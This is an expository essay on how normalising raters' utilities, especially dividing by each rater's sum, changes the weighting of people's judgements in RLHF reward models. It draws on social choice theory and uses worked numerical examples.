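# Unit-sum normalisation of rater utilities in reward modelling: the social-choice arguments and where they fail

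## Background: utilities, welfare sums and reward models

Unit-sum normalisation puts different people's preferences on one scale before adding them up. Each person has a utility for each option, a number for how good they consider it. The procedure divides each person's utilities by that person's total, so that each person's utilities sum to one. It is common in social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups turn individual preferences into collective decisions. A similar problem arises in reward modelling, a step in training language models. People called raters, or annotators, judge a language model's responses, and they don't all agree. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgements and to steer the first model.

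Suppose two raters score the same three responses from 0 to 100, one generously and one sparingly.

| Response | Generous rater | Sparing rater | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95 | 10 | 105 |
| B | 60 | 25 | 85 |
| C | 80 | 20 | 100 |

A developer who adds the scores picks A, the response that the sparing rater likes least. The generous rater's scores span 35 points and the sparing rater's only 15, so the generous rater mostly decides the outcome. If the developer first divides each rater's scores by their total, B wins narrowly. If the developer instead rescales each rater's scores to run from 0 to 1, C wins, even though the raters' opinions are the same in all three calculations.

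The sparing rater's scores may lie close together because this person thinks the three responses are about equally good, or because they care as much as the other rater does and just write small numbers. Both explanations fit the scores, so we would need other information to tell which is right.

In PRISM, a public dataset, some 1,500 participants scored language model responses from 0 to 100. Raj (2026) notes in *PEBS* that some of them compress the scale, some stretch it and some start from a different baseline. Raj models a rater's score as a shared reward multiplied by that rater's slope, plus that rater's offset and an error. Under this model, two people with identical opinions can give very different scores.

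### What a utility number means

A ranking shows which of two options a person prefers, but not by how much. A cardinal utility also gives the relative sizes of the gaps between options, which are usually measured by asking about lotteries. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), someone choosing a holiday prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. This person is offered a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and the chance of Cardiff is raised until the lottery is exactly as attractive as a sure trip to Bangkok. If that happens at a chance of 3/4, then on a scale with Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, Bangkok has a utility of 1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 1 = 3/4.

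The 0 and the 1 were arbitrary, though. If we put Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5 instead, Bangkok has to be 4. The new utility is 4u + 1, where u is the old one, and it fits the person's choices equally well. On both scales, the step from Amsterdam to Bangkok is three times the step from Bangkok to Cardiff.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the general result in 1944. It has four conditions:

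- The person can compare any two lotteries.
- The comparisons never run in a circle.
- For any option ranked between two others, some lottery over those two is exactly as good (continuity).
- Mixing the same third prize into two lotteries, with the same probability, does not reverse the preference between them (independence).

A person whose preferences meet all four conditions chooses as if maximising the expected value of some utility function u. The only other functions that represent the same preferences in this way have the form au + b, where a > 0. Many people violate the independence condition in well-known experiments without seeming irrational, so the conditions are open to dispute.

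Developers don't usually ask raters to choose between lotteries. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) lists the forms of feedback they use as demonstrations, scalar ratings, critiques, natural-language comments and comparisons. Treating a score of 80 as a cardinal utility therefore means assuming that the rater's choices between lotteries would have put it at the same point on the scale. That may be roughly true, but the rating task does nothing to ensure it.

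### Why a sum needs a comparison between people

Two people can have exactly the same preferences over the three holidays and over every lottery between them, yet differ in how much the outcome matters to each. One may long to go to Cardiff, while the other merely dislikes it less than the alternatives. Their choices determine each person's utility only up to a multiplier and a constant, and don't determine how the two people's multipliers compare.

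The algebra is short. Let person i have utility uᵢ, which anyone may replace with aᵢuᵢ + bᵢ. When somebody compares option x with option y by adding up across people, the difference between the two sums is

Σᵢ aᵢ (uᵢ(x) − uᵢ(y)).

The constants bᵢ cancel, but the multipliers aᵢ remain and act as weights on people. In the table, doubling the sparing rater's scores changes the option with the highest sum from A to C. Choosing the multipliers amounts to an interpersonal comparison, a claim that one person's gain is larger or smaller than another's loss.

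Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem still holds when cardinal utilities replace rankings, if those utilities cannot be compared between people (*Social Choice Theory*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). With three or more options, no rule can then always produce a consistent group ranking, respect unanimous preferences, rank each pair of options by people's utilities for that pair alone, and avoid making one person a dictator. If gains and losses can be compared between people, adding up utilities meets all of these conditions.

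The classic objection to such comparisons comes from the economist Lionel Robbins's *Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science* (1932). Robbins was attacking a popular argument for redistribution, that moving a pound from a rich man to a poor man raises total utility because the rich man values it less. He accepted that each person values additional income less as their income grows, but denied that this justifies a comparison between two people. Observers who disagree about whether somebody prefers n to m can ask the person or watch what they choose. But no question or experiment will settle whether A gets more satisfaction from £1,000 than B gets from £2,000. Robbins called that kind of comparison "essentially normative" and wrote that it does not belong in pure science.

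Robbins knew that people make these comparisons every day, but he thought the comparisons rest on convention. He was willing to assume that people have equal capacity for satisfaction because the assumption was convenient. In a later reply to the economist Roy Harrod, reprinted in *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1997), he called the practical implications of their disagreement very slender. His objection is strongest when the numbers measure private feelings and weaker when they measure things an outsider can check, such as resources or health. A rater's liking for a response seems closer to a private feeling. So the developer with two columns of scores can pick multipliers for good reasons, but at least some of those reasons will be value judgements.

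### Sum, minimum and product

A welfare function combines everyone's utilities for an option into one number. Aziz, in *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities*, lists three that computer scientists use. Utilitarian welfare is the sum of utilities, egalitarian welfare is the minimum, and Nash welfare is the product. "Welfare" without a label usually means the sum.

The sum, the minimum and the product can rank responses differently. If the scores in the table are treated as utilities, A has the highest sum, B has the highest minimum (25, against 10 for A and 20 for C), and C has the highest product (1,600, against 950 for A and 1,500 for B). A simpler case from Halpern and colleagues isolates the role of inequality. One response gives everybody a utility of 2, and another gives half the people 3 and the other half 1. The sums are equal, but the first response has the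 higher minimum and product.

The sum, minimum and product also react differently to rescaling. Adding a constant to one rater's scores doesn't change how the sum ranks the options, but multiplying them can. Either change can affect the ranking by minimum, because the minimum depends on who is worse off in absolute terms. For example, multiplying the sparing rater's scores by four moves the highest minimum from B to C. Multiplying one person's utilities by a positive number multiplies every product by that number, so the ranking by product stays the same. But the product does depend on where zero is, and adding 60 points to each of the sparing rater's scores moves the highest product from C to A. Preferences over lotteries fix neither the zero point nor the unit, so a developer who switches to Nash welfare, which uses the product, no longer has to justify the unit but does have to justify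 the zero.

### How developers train a reward model

Reward modelling is part of reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the standard procedure, which runs roughly like this:

1. Developers take a language model that they have already fine-tuned on good example answers, and sample two or more responses to each prompt.
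2. Raters score the responses, rank them, or say which of two is better.
3. Developers fit one reward model to all the judgements. They often take a pretrained language model, remove its final layer and add a new one that outputs a single number for each response.
4. Developers train the language model to produce responses with a high predicted reward, and subtract a penalty when it drifts from its starting point.

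Without the penalty, the language model could learn to exploit flaws in the reward model. The penalty is τ × KL, where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new distribution over responses has moved from the old one, and τ sets the penalty's strength. In the ideal case, training multiplies the original probability of each response by exp(reward/τ), then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. The size of a reward gap therefore matters as well as its sign. A gap of 0.5 between two responses multiplies the odds in favour of the higher-reward response by about 1.6 when τ is 1, and by almost 150 when τ is 0.1. A small error in how developers combined the raters' utilities can therefore make a large difference to what the finished model writes.

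In production, developers repeat the cycle with new data and new reward models (*Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). Some skip the separate reward model and train the language model directly on the preference data, which still pools many people's judgements into one model. The best-known of these direct methods is direct preference optimisation. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) treats them as close relatives of RLHF.

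Step 3 combines the raters' judgements, which is easy to miss because no developer has to write down a welfare function. The standard fitting procedure ignores which rater made which judgement, and so produces a single reward for everyone.

### Scores and comparisons

Comparisons are the most common form of feedback in step 2. People find it much easier to say which of two answers is better than to write an ideal answer. Comparisons also avoid the problem of the sparing rater's low baseline, since "B is better than A" doesn't depend on a baseline. But a single comparison doesn't show how strongly the rater prefers B.

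To get from choices back to numbers, developers usually rely on the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives the probability that a rater prefers response y to response y′:

P(y preferred to y′) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β [u(y) − u(y′)])).

Here u is the rater's utility and β, the inverse temperature, measures how reliably a difference in utility shows up in the rater's choices. A rater whose utilities for two responses differ by 1 picks the better response about 73% of the time when β is 1 and about 95% of the time when β is 3. One way to derive the formula, used in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026), is to suppose that the rater adds a random disturbance to each response's utility and then picks the response with the higher total. The disturbances follow the Gumbel distribution, which has a bell-like curve.

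Developers then substitute a single reward function for u, choosing the one that makes the recorded choices most probable. Adding the same constant to every reward leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so the data determine only differences in reward. The unit is also ambiguous, because a rater with a utility gap of 3 and a β of 1 chooses exactly like a rater with a gap of 1 and a β of 3. Training on comparisons starts to affect raters' scales through this ambiguity.

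### Noise and disagreement about values

Suppose that 100 raters each compare two responses once, and 60 pick the first. Everybody may slightly prefer the first, with 40 people picking the second by mistake, or 60 people may prefer the first and 40 the second, with no mistakes. The Bradley-Terry fit is the same either way, a reward gap of about 0.4 with β at 1, but the welfare sums can rank the responses differently. If everybody prefers the first response, it has the higher sum. If 60 people would each gain 1 unit of utility from the first response and the other 40 would each lose 3, the second has the higher sum.

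*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) treats disagreement between raters as noise when it comes from inattention, unclear guidelines or mistakes, and as signal when the task requires raters to draw on their own beliefs and experience. Both kinds occur in practice. For *Diverging Preferences* (2024), researchers read samples of disagreements from two preference datasets and traced many of them to taste in style and format, or to different views of how a model should refuse a request. HelpSteer2, a public dataset, was released without its high-disagreement samples. Filtering them out is sensible if the disagreement is error, but if it reflects taste, the filter removes the cases where combining raters' preferences is hardest.

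*Beyond Consensus* (2026) separates systematic variation between annotators, which a model can learn, from random variation, which it can't. The sparing rater doesn't fit either category well, because a habit of writing low numbers is systematic but may not reflect any difference in values. A rater may also have had no settled preference to report, and rescaling can't help with that. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) points out that the standard pipeline relies on the assumptions that raters have such preferences and that the rating task can capture them.

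How much this should worry a developer depends on the raters' role. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles. Raters may extend the designers' own judgement to cases the designers have no time for, supply evidence about facts or about what a community thinks, or hold some authority of their own as representatives of the public. When raters stand in for the designers, disagreement is mostly noise and the designers may overrule anyone, so there is little reason to give each rater an equal total utility. When raters represent the public, how much weight each one gets is a question of fairness, which Coyne thinks needs further moral argument to answer.

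## What dividing by the sum does, and how it differs from other rescalings

Dividing by the sum is one of several rescalings that put raters on a common scale. In the formulas below, uᵢ(y) is rater i's utility for response y, and the sum, maximum, minimum, mean and standard deviation (sd) are all taken over the same m responses.

| Normalisation | Formula | What becomes equal across raters |
|---|---|---|
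| Unit-sum | uᵢ(y) / sumᵢ | The total, at 1 |
| Unit-maximum | uᵢ(y) / maxᵢ | The favourite response, at 1 |
| Unit-range | (uᵢ(y) − minᵢ) / (maxᵢ − minᵢ) | The worst response, at 0, and the best, at 1 |
| z-score | (uᵢ(y) − meanᵢ) / sdᵢ | The mean, at 0, and the standard deviation, at 1 |

The names for these rescalings vary between papers. In *Optimized Distortion and Proportional Fairness in Voting*, Ebadian, Kahng and colleagues (2024) use "unit-range" for any utilities with a maximum of 1, which is unit-maximum in the table. They mention only in a footnote that other definitions also require a minimum of 0. In *Truthful Approximations to Range Voting*, Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen (2013) fix both ends. Because u and au + b represent the same preferences, they take the version that runs from 0 to 1 as standard. They concede that adding up such utilities is "arguably ad hoc", but point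 out that range voting, in which voters score the candidates and the highest total wins, aims to maximise exactly this sum. They also argue that asking people to score candidates from 0 to 1 makes no sense without some instruction about what 0 and 1 stand for. The same applies to asking a rater to use a slider from 0 to 100.

Social choice theorists rarely carry out the division themselves. *Computational Aspects of Distortion* (2026), which studies how much welfare a voting rule can lose when it has only people's rankings to work with, assumes that each person's utilities already sum to one, "following the literature". According to *Best of Both Distortion Worlds* (2023), this is equivalent to allowing any non-negative utilities and normalising them when computing welfare. A developer who divides real scores is plainly choosing how much each rater counts, but the same choice is easy to mistake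 for a harmless simplification when it is made as an assumption.

### Why broad tastes count for less

Only the multipliers on raters' utilities can change how responses rank by summed utility across raters, so each normalisation is in effect a choice of weights. Unit-sum weights each rater by one over the sum of that rater's utilities, so someone who likes many responses gets a small weight.

Suppose raters 1 and 2 both score responses A, B and C at 100, 80 and 20, while rater 3 scores them at 0, 0 and 10. The sums across the three raters are:

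| Method | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | 200 | 160 | 50 |
| Unit-maximum | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| Unit-range | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| z-score | 1.25 | 0.08 | −1.33 |
| Unit-sum | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.2 |

Only unit-sum selects C, the response that two of the three raters like least. Raters 1 and 2 each put A 80 points above C, and rater 3 puts C 10 points above A. For C to beat A, one of rater 3's points has to count for more than 16 of rater 1's. Unit-sum divides rater 1's scores by 200 and rater 3's by 10, so one of rater 3's points counts for 20 of rater 1's. Under unit-range, it counts for 8.

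After the division, the gap between rater 3's best and worst responses is 1, compared with 0.4 for each of the other raters, because rater 3 puts every point on one response. Rater 3's small numbers don't cause this. If rater 3 had given C 100 points instead of 10, every normalised figure in the table would be the same. Unit-sum would still give rater 3 twice the weight of rater 1, because rater 1 spreads a total of 200 points over three responses and rater 3 would put 100 on one.

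The effect grows with the number of responses. In an example with ten raters and ten responses, nine raters like the same nine responses equally and give the tenth a zero, and the last rater likes only the tenth. Under unit-sum, each of the nine raters contributes 1/9 to each response they like, so each of those responses totals 1. The tenth response also totals 1, from a single rater. Under unit-range, each of the first nine responses would total 9 and the tenth would total 1.

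Dividing by the sum is a strange way to treat raters who are easy to please. It makes more sense for raters whose totals are large because they score generously, since it corrects that habit. But the formula is the same for both, and a developer who has only the scores can't tell them apart.

Unit-sum has an advantage over unit-range when a rater barely distinguishes between the responses. Wang, Nabavi and Rangaiah (2024), in *Selected Multi-Criteria Decision-Making Methods and Their Applications to Product and System Design*, compare the same formulas in engineering, where each column of numbers belongs to a design objective instead of a person. If a column's values are all positive and within about 5% of each other, dividing by the sum puts each near 1/m and dividing by the maximum puts each near 1. Max-min scaling, the engineers' name for unit-range, still stretches them from 0 to 1. So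 a rater who scores three responses at 95, 97 and 100 has almost no influence under unit-sum, where the gap between best and worst is 0.017, but full influence under unit-range, where the gap is 1. If those differences are mostly noise, unit-range amplifies it.

However, unit-sum reduces this rater's influence only because the scores are far from zero. Another rater who scores the same responses at 0, 2 and 5 has the same gaps in points but a total of 7 instead of 292, so unit-sum gives the second rater about 42 times the weight of the first.

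### Changing the unit and changing the zero

Multiplying all of a rater's scores by a positive number a has no effect on unit-sum, because a appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels. Adding a constant b to every score turns u(y) / sum into

(u(y) + b) / (sum + m × b).

Adding a positive constant b to each of a rater's m scores shrinks the normalised gap between two responses d points apart from d / sum to d / (sum + m × b), where sum is the total of the original scores. As b grows, every normalised score approaches 1/m and the rater has less influence on the result.

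Adding a constant to a rater's scores can change the winner under unit-sum. Suppose raters 1 and 2 each give A 80 points and C 20, and rater 3 gives A 0 and C 100. A wins by 1.6 to 1.4. If raters 1 and 2 each add 20 points to both scores, giving A 100 and C 40, their preferences stay the same, including their preferences over lotteries. But their normalised utilities become about 0.71 and 0.29, and C wins by 1.57 to 1.43. Adding 10 points instead would produce a tie.

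Unit-maximum has the same weakness, though A would still win in this example after the change, by 2 to 1.8. Unit-range and z-scores don't have it, because both subtract each rater's own reference point before dividing.

Developers can shift the zero without noticing, because a five-point scale may run from 1 to 5 or from 0 to 4, and few people would expect the labels to matter. Suppose again that raters score ten responses. One rater gives the top mark to a single response and the bottom mark to the rest, and another gives the top mark to nine and the bottom mark to one. On the 1-to-5 scale their totals are 14 and 46, so the first rater has 3.3 times the weight of the second. On the 0-to-4 scale their totals are 4 and 36, so the first rater has 9 times the weight. In Raj's model of the PRISM scores, each rater also has a personal offset. Unit-sum normalisation leaves that offset in the denominator,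 so a high baseline reduces the rater's weight.

Whether this matters depends on whether zero means anything. When people divide up goods, receiving nothing is a natural zero. Translation research has one too. In *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2024), professional translators marked errors in machine translations, and a formula converted the type and severity of each error into points, so a translation without errors scored zero. Harsh raters produced larger numbers and would have dominated the averages, so the researchers tried several corrections. One multiplied each rater's scores by a constant to give every rater the same mean. If every rater judges the same number of items, this is the same as unit-sum normalisation with a target other than 1. Another used z-scores.

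Riley and colleagues simulated repeated evaluations by sampling from nearly 140,000 ratings. They measured how often a second evaluation put the translation systems in the same order wherever the first had found a significant difference. They recommend z-scores only weakly, because z-scores helped most in study designs they advise against. The test measures repeatability, so it can't show whose standards deserve more weight. They also tried a correction that gave some weight back to raters who had marked more errors, on the hypothesis that experts rarely mark false errors but often miss real ones. If so, a large total is a sign of careful work, and making totals equal discards that information.

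A rater's liking for a chatbot's answer has no natural zero. The bottom of the slider is only the lowest score the form allows, so one rater may use it for a slightly dull answer while another reserves it for a dangerous one.

### What negative scores do

Unit-sum normalisation needs utilities that are zero or above, with at least one above zero. Wang and colleagues warn that positive and negative values in a column may cancel and sum to zero, making the division impossible. A small positive sum already causes problems because dividing by it inflates the utilities, and a negative sum is worse because dividing by it reverses their order.

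Suppose a rater gives A a score of 3 and B a score of −1, and the score for C falls.

- If C is −1, the sum is 1 and the scores stay at 3, −1 and −1.
- If C is −1.9, the sum is 0.1 and the scores become 30, −10 and −19. The rater dislikes C slightly more than before, and now has ten times the weight.
- If C is −2, the sum is 0 and there is no result.
- If C is −3, the sum is −1 and the scores become −3, 1 and 3. The rater's ranking has turned upside down, with C at the top.

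Reward models fitted to comparisons can have this problem because their outputs are often negative and have no fixed zero. Dividing by the sum of the absolute values would preserve the ranking, but the rater's weight would still depend on where zero is. The developer could also shift everyone's scores until none is negative, but would then have to decide how far.

*Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice* (Ge, Kehne and Vorobeychik, 2025), whose motivating case is RLHF, assumes non-negative utilities to avoid a "mixed-sign objective". The possible responses to a prompt are too numerous to list, so the paper describes each response by a set of features and each person by the weights they put on those features. Each person's weights sum to one. If someone puts 0.7 on accuracy and 0.3 on brevity, a response with feature values of 0.5 and 0.5 has a utility of 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.5.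 Because the normalisation applies to weights instead of utilities, two people's total utilities over the available responses can differ. Ordinary unit-sum is the special case in which every response has exactly one feature and shares it with no other response.

### Normalisers from the study of moral uncertainty

Philosophers face the same problem when they ask how someone should act when unsure which moral theory is right. Each theory evaluates the options in its own unit, so the person needs a common scale before adding up the evaluations, weighted by how likely each theory is. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* compares six ways to build that scale and treats the problem of comparing people as formally analogous. When applied to raters, each method divides a rater's utilities by a different quantity calculated from them. The table applies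 these six methods, along with unit-sum, unit-maximum and a later proposal based on random dictatorship, to the three raters who scored A, B and C.

| Normalisation | Divisor, which becomes equal across raters | Rater 3's weight relative to rater 1's |
|---|---|---|
| Unit-sum | Sum | 20 |
| Mean-min | Mean minus minimum | 14 |
| Unit-maximum | Maximum | 10 |
| Unit-range | Maximum minus minimum | 8 |
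| Median deviation | Average distance from the median | 8 |
| Mean difference | Average gap between two responses | 8 |
| Variance (z-score) | Standard deviation | 7.2 |
| Max-mean | Maximum minus mean | 5 |
| Random dictator | Maximum minus expected utility if a randomly chosen rater decides | 4 |

C needs a ratio above 16 to win, so unit-sum is again the only method that selects it.

Mean-min is the rescaling most similar to unit-sum. Amartya Sen described a version of it in 1970, in which the worst option gets 0 and the utilities sum to 1. He used it to argue that unit-range has no special claim to fairness when other rules are just as symmetrical, and did not recommend it. In the three-rater example, Sen's version gives A 1.14 and C 1.00, while plain unit-sum gives A 1.0 and C 1.2. The reversal comes entirely from the 20 points that raters 1 and 2 gave to the response they liked least.

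*Statistical normalization methods* also gives an argument against mean-min that applies to unit-sum. Suppose that on one theory most options are good and a few are terrible, and that a second theory reverses this, so that most are bad and a few are excellent. The two theories are mirror images, so it seems that their differences should count equally. But mean-min favours the theory with a few excellent options, and max-mean favours the other. Among ten responses, mean-min and unit-sum both give a rater who likes only one response nine times the weight of a rater who likes all but one. Unit-range and variance normalisation give the two raters equal weight.

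Max-mean still has an appealing interpretation. *Intertheoretic utility comparison examples*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the gap between maximum and mean as the amount of utility that an agent ignorant of its own utility function would give up to learn it. Learning it lets the agent pick the best option instead of picking at random and expecting the mean. Max-mean therefore makes the gain from getting one's favourite option rather than a random one equal for everyone.

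A random pick is an odd baseline because it includes options that nobody wants. The random-dictator method instead picks a person at random and takes that person's favourite. In the example, it picks A with probability 2/3 and C with probability 1/3. Rater 1's expected utility from this lottery is 73.3, which is 26.7 below their maximum, and rater 3's is 3.3, which is 6.7 below theirs. Dividing by these shortfalls gives raters 1 and 2 a gap of 3 each between their best and worst responses, and rater 3 a gap of 1.5. Raters 1 and 2 already outnumber rater 3, and the method also gives each of them twice rater 3's influence, because the lottery is more likely to pick the majority's favourite. It is the only method in the table in which one rater's rescaling depends on the other raters' preferences.

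The case for variance normalisation starts with a rater who scores everything the same. Such a rater has no effect on the ranking of the sums, so one could measure a rater's influence by how far their scores are from the nearest set of identical scores. With ordinary straight-line distance, this measure is proportional to the standard deviation. Using the sum of the absolute differences as the distance gives median deviation, and using only the largest difference gives unit-range. Mean-min and max-mean don't correspond to any of these distances.

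Unit-sum normalisation also adds up changes, but it measures them from a score of zero for every response, so a rater's total is the distance from that baseline. A rater who gives every response 80 points has a large total but no preference between any two responses. By this measure, the rater has used a full share of influence without affecting anything, which is hard to reconcile with equal influence.

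*Statistical normalization methods* tentatively favours variance normalisation. Unit-range normalisation depends only on the highest and lowest utilities, so it favours theories that sort nearly everything into two groups. The paper's example is a woman who is 99% confident in a form of utilitarianism with upper and lower limits on value, and 1% confident in a theory that absolutely forbids lying. Unit-range normalisation makes a lie as bad on the second theory as ten billion lives of agony are on the first, which implies that she should not lie to a murderer to save her family. The same pattern occurs with raters. If one person gives five responses 1 and five 0, and another gives one response 1, one 0 and eight 0.5, unit-range normalisation leaves both sets of scores unchanged. Variance normalisation scales the second person's scores by a factor about 2.2 times as large as the first's.

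Developers of translation metrics tend to use variance normalisation, which they call z-scoring. *SSA-COMET* (2025) presents a model that learns from human ratings to score translations for African languages. Its developers converted each evaluator's ratings to z-scores, then rescaled them to run from 0 to 1. The second step resembles unit-range, but its endpoints were the average of the 800 lowest z-scores and the average of the 800 highest across all languages. Apart from clipping at the ends, this step multiplied everyone's z-scores by the same factor, so only the z-scoring affected the evaluators' relative weights.

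*Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) describes another normaliser from economics, due to Marc Fleurbaey and Stéphane Zuber, that makes a little extra consumption at the poverty line equally valuable for everybody. It sets the scale by a level of consumption rather than by a statistic of each person's utilities. The same paper uses the name relative utilitarianism for adding up unit-range utilities, a rule that several sets of axioms support. Aziz applies that name to sums of normalised utilities more generally, which could lead a reader to credit unit-sum with axiomatic support that economists established for unit-range.

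All the statistical methods also need a decision about which options to include. A narrow normalisation rescales within each choice (for raters, each prompt), while a broad one rescales across all the choices that might come up. Narrow normalisation makes every prompt equally important to everyone, so a nurse who cares much more about medical answers than limericks can't express that. It can also lead to circular choices. With only two responses at a time, unit-range gives 1 to each rater's preferred response and 0 to the other, which is majority voting, and majorities can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

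*Statistical normalization methods* favours the broad version for these reasons, though it says this version is much harder to use, because one has to know roughly where each option stands among all possible options. Gustafsson's *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* raises a further problem for variance normalisation, which sometimes prescribes a sequence of choices with lower expected moral value than the opposite choices, according to every theory the person finds at all credible.

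## The moral arguments: equal say, freedom from scale, and share of possible satisfaction

According to Aziz, papers that assume unit-sum utilities usually either cite earlier papers that did so or give one or two reasons. His 2019 note collects seven. Three are technical: a fixed total stops people from gaining influence by exaggerating, it makes useful welfare guarantees possible, and those guarantees carry over to an approximate form of efficiency that needs no comparison between people. The other four concern what normalised utilities mean and why adding them up might be fair. They are freedom from arbitrary scales, each person's share of possible satisfaction, equal say, and the interpretation of utilities as probabilities of liking.

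### A patient and some raters who barely care

Suppose a user asks whether it is safe to take ibuprofen with warfarin, a blood thinner. Response A warns that the combination can cause serious bleeding. Response B is friendlier but omits the warning. For one rater, who takes warfarin, A is worth 90 and B is worth 0. The other raters take no medicine and slightly prefer B's tone. Some are lukewarm about both, with utilities of 4 for A and 6 for B. Others are satisfied with both, with utilities of 80 and 82.

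Suppose also that these are everyone's true utilities on one common scale, something no developer could observe. The patient loses 90 points if B wins, and each of the others loses 2 if A wins. The table shows how many of the others it takes to outvote the patient.

| Rescaling | Lukewarm raters needed | Contented raters needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46 | 46 |
| Unit-sum | 6 | 82 |
| Unit-maximum | 4 | 42 |
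| Unit-range | 2 | 2 |

In *A welfarist critique of social choice theory*, Lehtinen (2015) defends using assumed utilities to evaluate voting rules, even though nobody can measure them. He proposes defining the best candidate as the one with the highest sum of utilities, then studying how often each rule elects that candidate. The comparison is fair as long as every rule is tested on the same assumed utilities.

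### Freedom from scale

Aziz's first reason is that sums of utilities depend on the scale each person happens to use, and normalising removes this dependence. Spelled out, the argument runs:

1. A rater's utilities have no natural unit, so multiplying them all by ten changes nothing about the rater.
2. A pooling rule should not change its verdict when nothing about the raters has changed.
3. Adding up raw utilities can change the verdict in exactly this way.
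4. So developers should normalise each rater's utilities before adding them.

The argument from freedom from scale relies on the doubtful claim that the unit of a rater's utilities carries no information. Nobody disputes the arithmetic, and it is hard to deny that a mere change of notation should make no difference.

*Two Platitudes about Interpersonal Comparisons* points out that choice behaviour alone can't determine how strongly one person prefers something compared with another person. But there may still be a fact about who cares more, which other kinds of evidence bear on. In the ibuprofen case, a developer who learned that one rater takes warfarin would have good reason to think that this rater has more at stake, even though no pattern of choices between lotteries would reveal it.

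Dividing the patient's utilities by 45 could therefore mean two things. It could describe the same patient in larger units, in which case the verdict should stay the same. Or it could describe a different person, who cares as little about the warning as the others care about tone, in which case the verdict probably should change. The numbers change in the same way in both cases, so a rule that ignores every change of scale also ignores a real difference in how much someone cares.

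Economists have tried to find a common unit for comparing different people's utilities. *Fair Utilitarianism* (Fleurbaey and Zuber, 2021) reviews several attempts. In 1881, Francis Edgeworth proposed that the smallest difference a person can notice is worth the same to everybody. Other researchers treat answers to happiness surveys as direct measures of utility. John Harsanyi imagined people who compare living one person's life with living another's, without knowing who they will turn out to be. All three approaches remain disputed, so a developer can't look up the right conversion rate. But if any of them works even roughly, raters' scales carry some information, and normalising throws it away.

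Fleurbaey and Zuber note that advocates of unit-range, such as John Isbell and Uzi Segal, often stipulate as a matter of fairness that society should treat the best option as if it meant the same to everyone, without claiming that it does. This is a respectable position, but it needs an argument about fairness because it no longer rests on the unit being meaningless.

Amartya Sen objected in *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970) that fairness may not pick out one rescaling either. He called the argument that unit-range is fair "dubious", first because there are "other systems with comparable symmetry", such as the version with a fixed total. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* quotes the passage.

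Sen was attacking unit-range and brought in the fixed total only as a rival, but his objection applies equally to unit-sum. Someone who defends unit-sum because it treats all raters by the same formula has to explain why that formula is better than unit-range, unit-maximum or z-scores, which also remove the unit by applying one formula to everybody. Aziz mentions another alternative in a footnote, Nash welfare, which multiplies utilities together, so the unit doesn't matter. A developer therefore can't use freedom from scale to decide whether it should take 2, 4 or 6 lukewarm raters to outvote the patient.

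Another problem with dividing by the sum is that a rater's zero point is as arbitrary as the unit. The lukewarm and contented raters' utilities differ only by a constant of 76, so anyone who believes that utilities represent only preferences over lotteries should treat the two groups alike. Unit-range normalisation treats them alike, but unit-sum gives a lukewarm rater about 16 times the weight of a contented one. Anyone defending unit-sum on grounds of scale must believe that the zero is meaningful even though the unit is arbitrary, which is hard to believe about a rater reading two answers.

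### Share of possible satisfaction

Aziz's second reason for normalising is that the fraction of their maximum possible utility that each person achieves may matter more morally than the absolute amount. If dividing by the sum gives this fraction, then unit-sum utilities are the right ones to use.

When goods are being divided, unit-sum normalisation expresses a person's utility as a share of their possible satisfaction. Suppose an heir values a piano at 60, a car at 30 and a painting at 10, and these values can be added together. The heir could receive all three, worth 100 in total, so getting only the piano and the painting gives 70% of the possible satisfaction.

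A user who asks a question gets one response, so the sum of utilities over all responses doesn't correspond to any possible outcome. Suppose one rater values each of four responses at 80, while another values one at 80 and the other three at 0. Unit-sum gives the first rater a utility of 1/4 whichever response arrives, and the second a utility of 1 when their favourite arrives. Both are then as satisfied as they could be, but the second counts four times as much. Dividing by the maximum instead gives both a utility of 1, as the argument requires.

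Language models sample their responses, so they may answer the same question differently on different occasions. A rater's expected utility is then an average over responses, which can't exceed the utility of the best one. So the argument from possible satisfaction still supports unit-maximum rather than unit-sum, at least when zero utility is meaningful. When it isn't, a natural substitute is to measure how far the response's utility lies from the rater's worst towards their best, which is unit-range.

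The concern for each person's share of possible satisfaction also fits poorly with adding up utilities. Aziz writes that approximating egalitarian welfare, which is the minimum across people and not the sum, captures this concern. In the earlier example, two raters scored responses A, B and C at 100, 80 and 20, and the third scored them at 0, 0 and 10. Response A gives the first two raters all of their possible satisfaction and the third none. Response C gives the first two 20% each and the third 100%. A developer who wants to guarantee everybody some share should choose C, while one who adds up the shares will choose A, which totals 2.0 against 1.4 for C. Unit-sum also selects C in this example, but it does so by inflating the third rater's utilities, and it doesn't guarantee anyone a minimum share.

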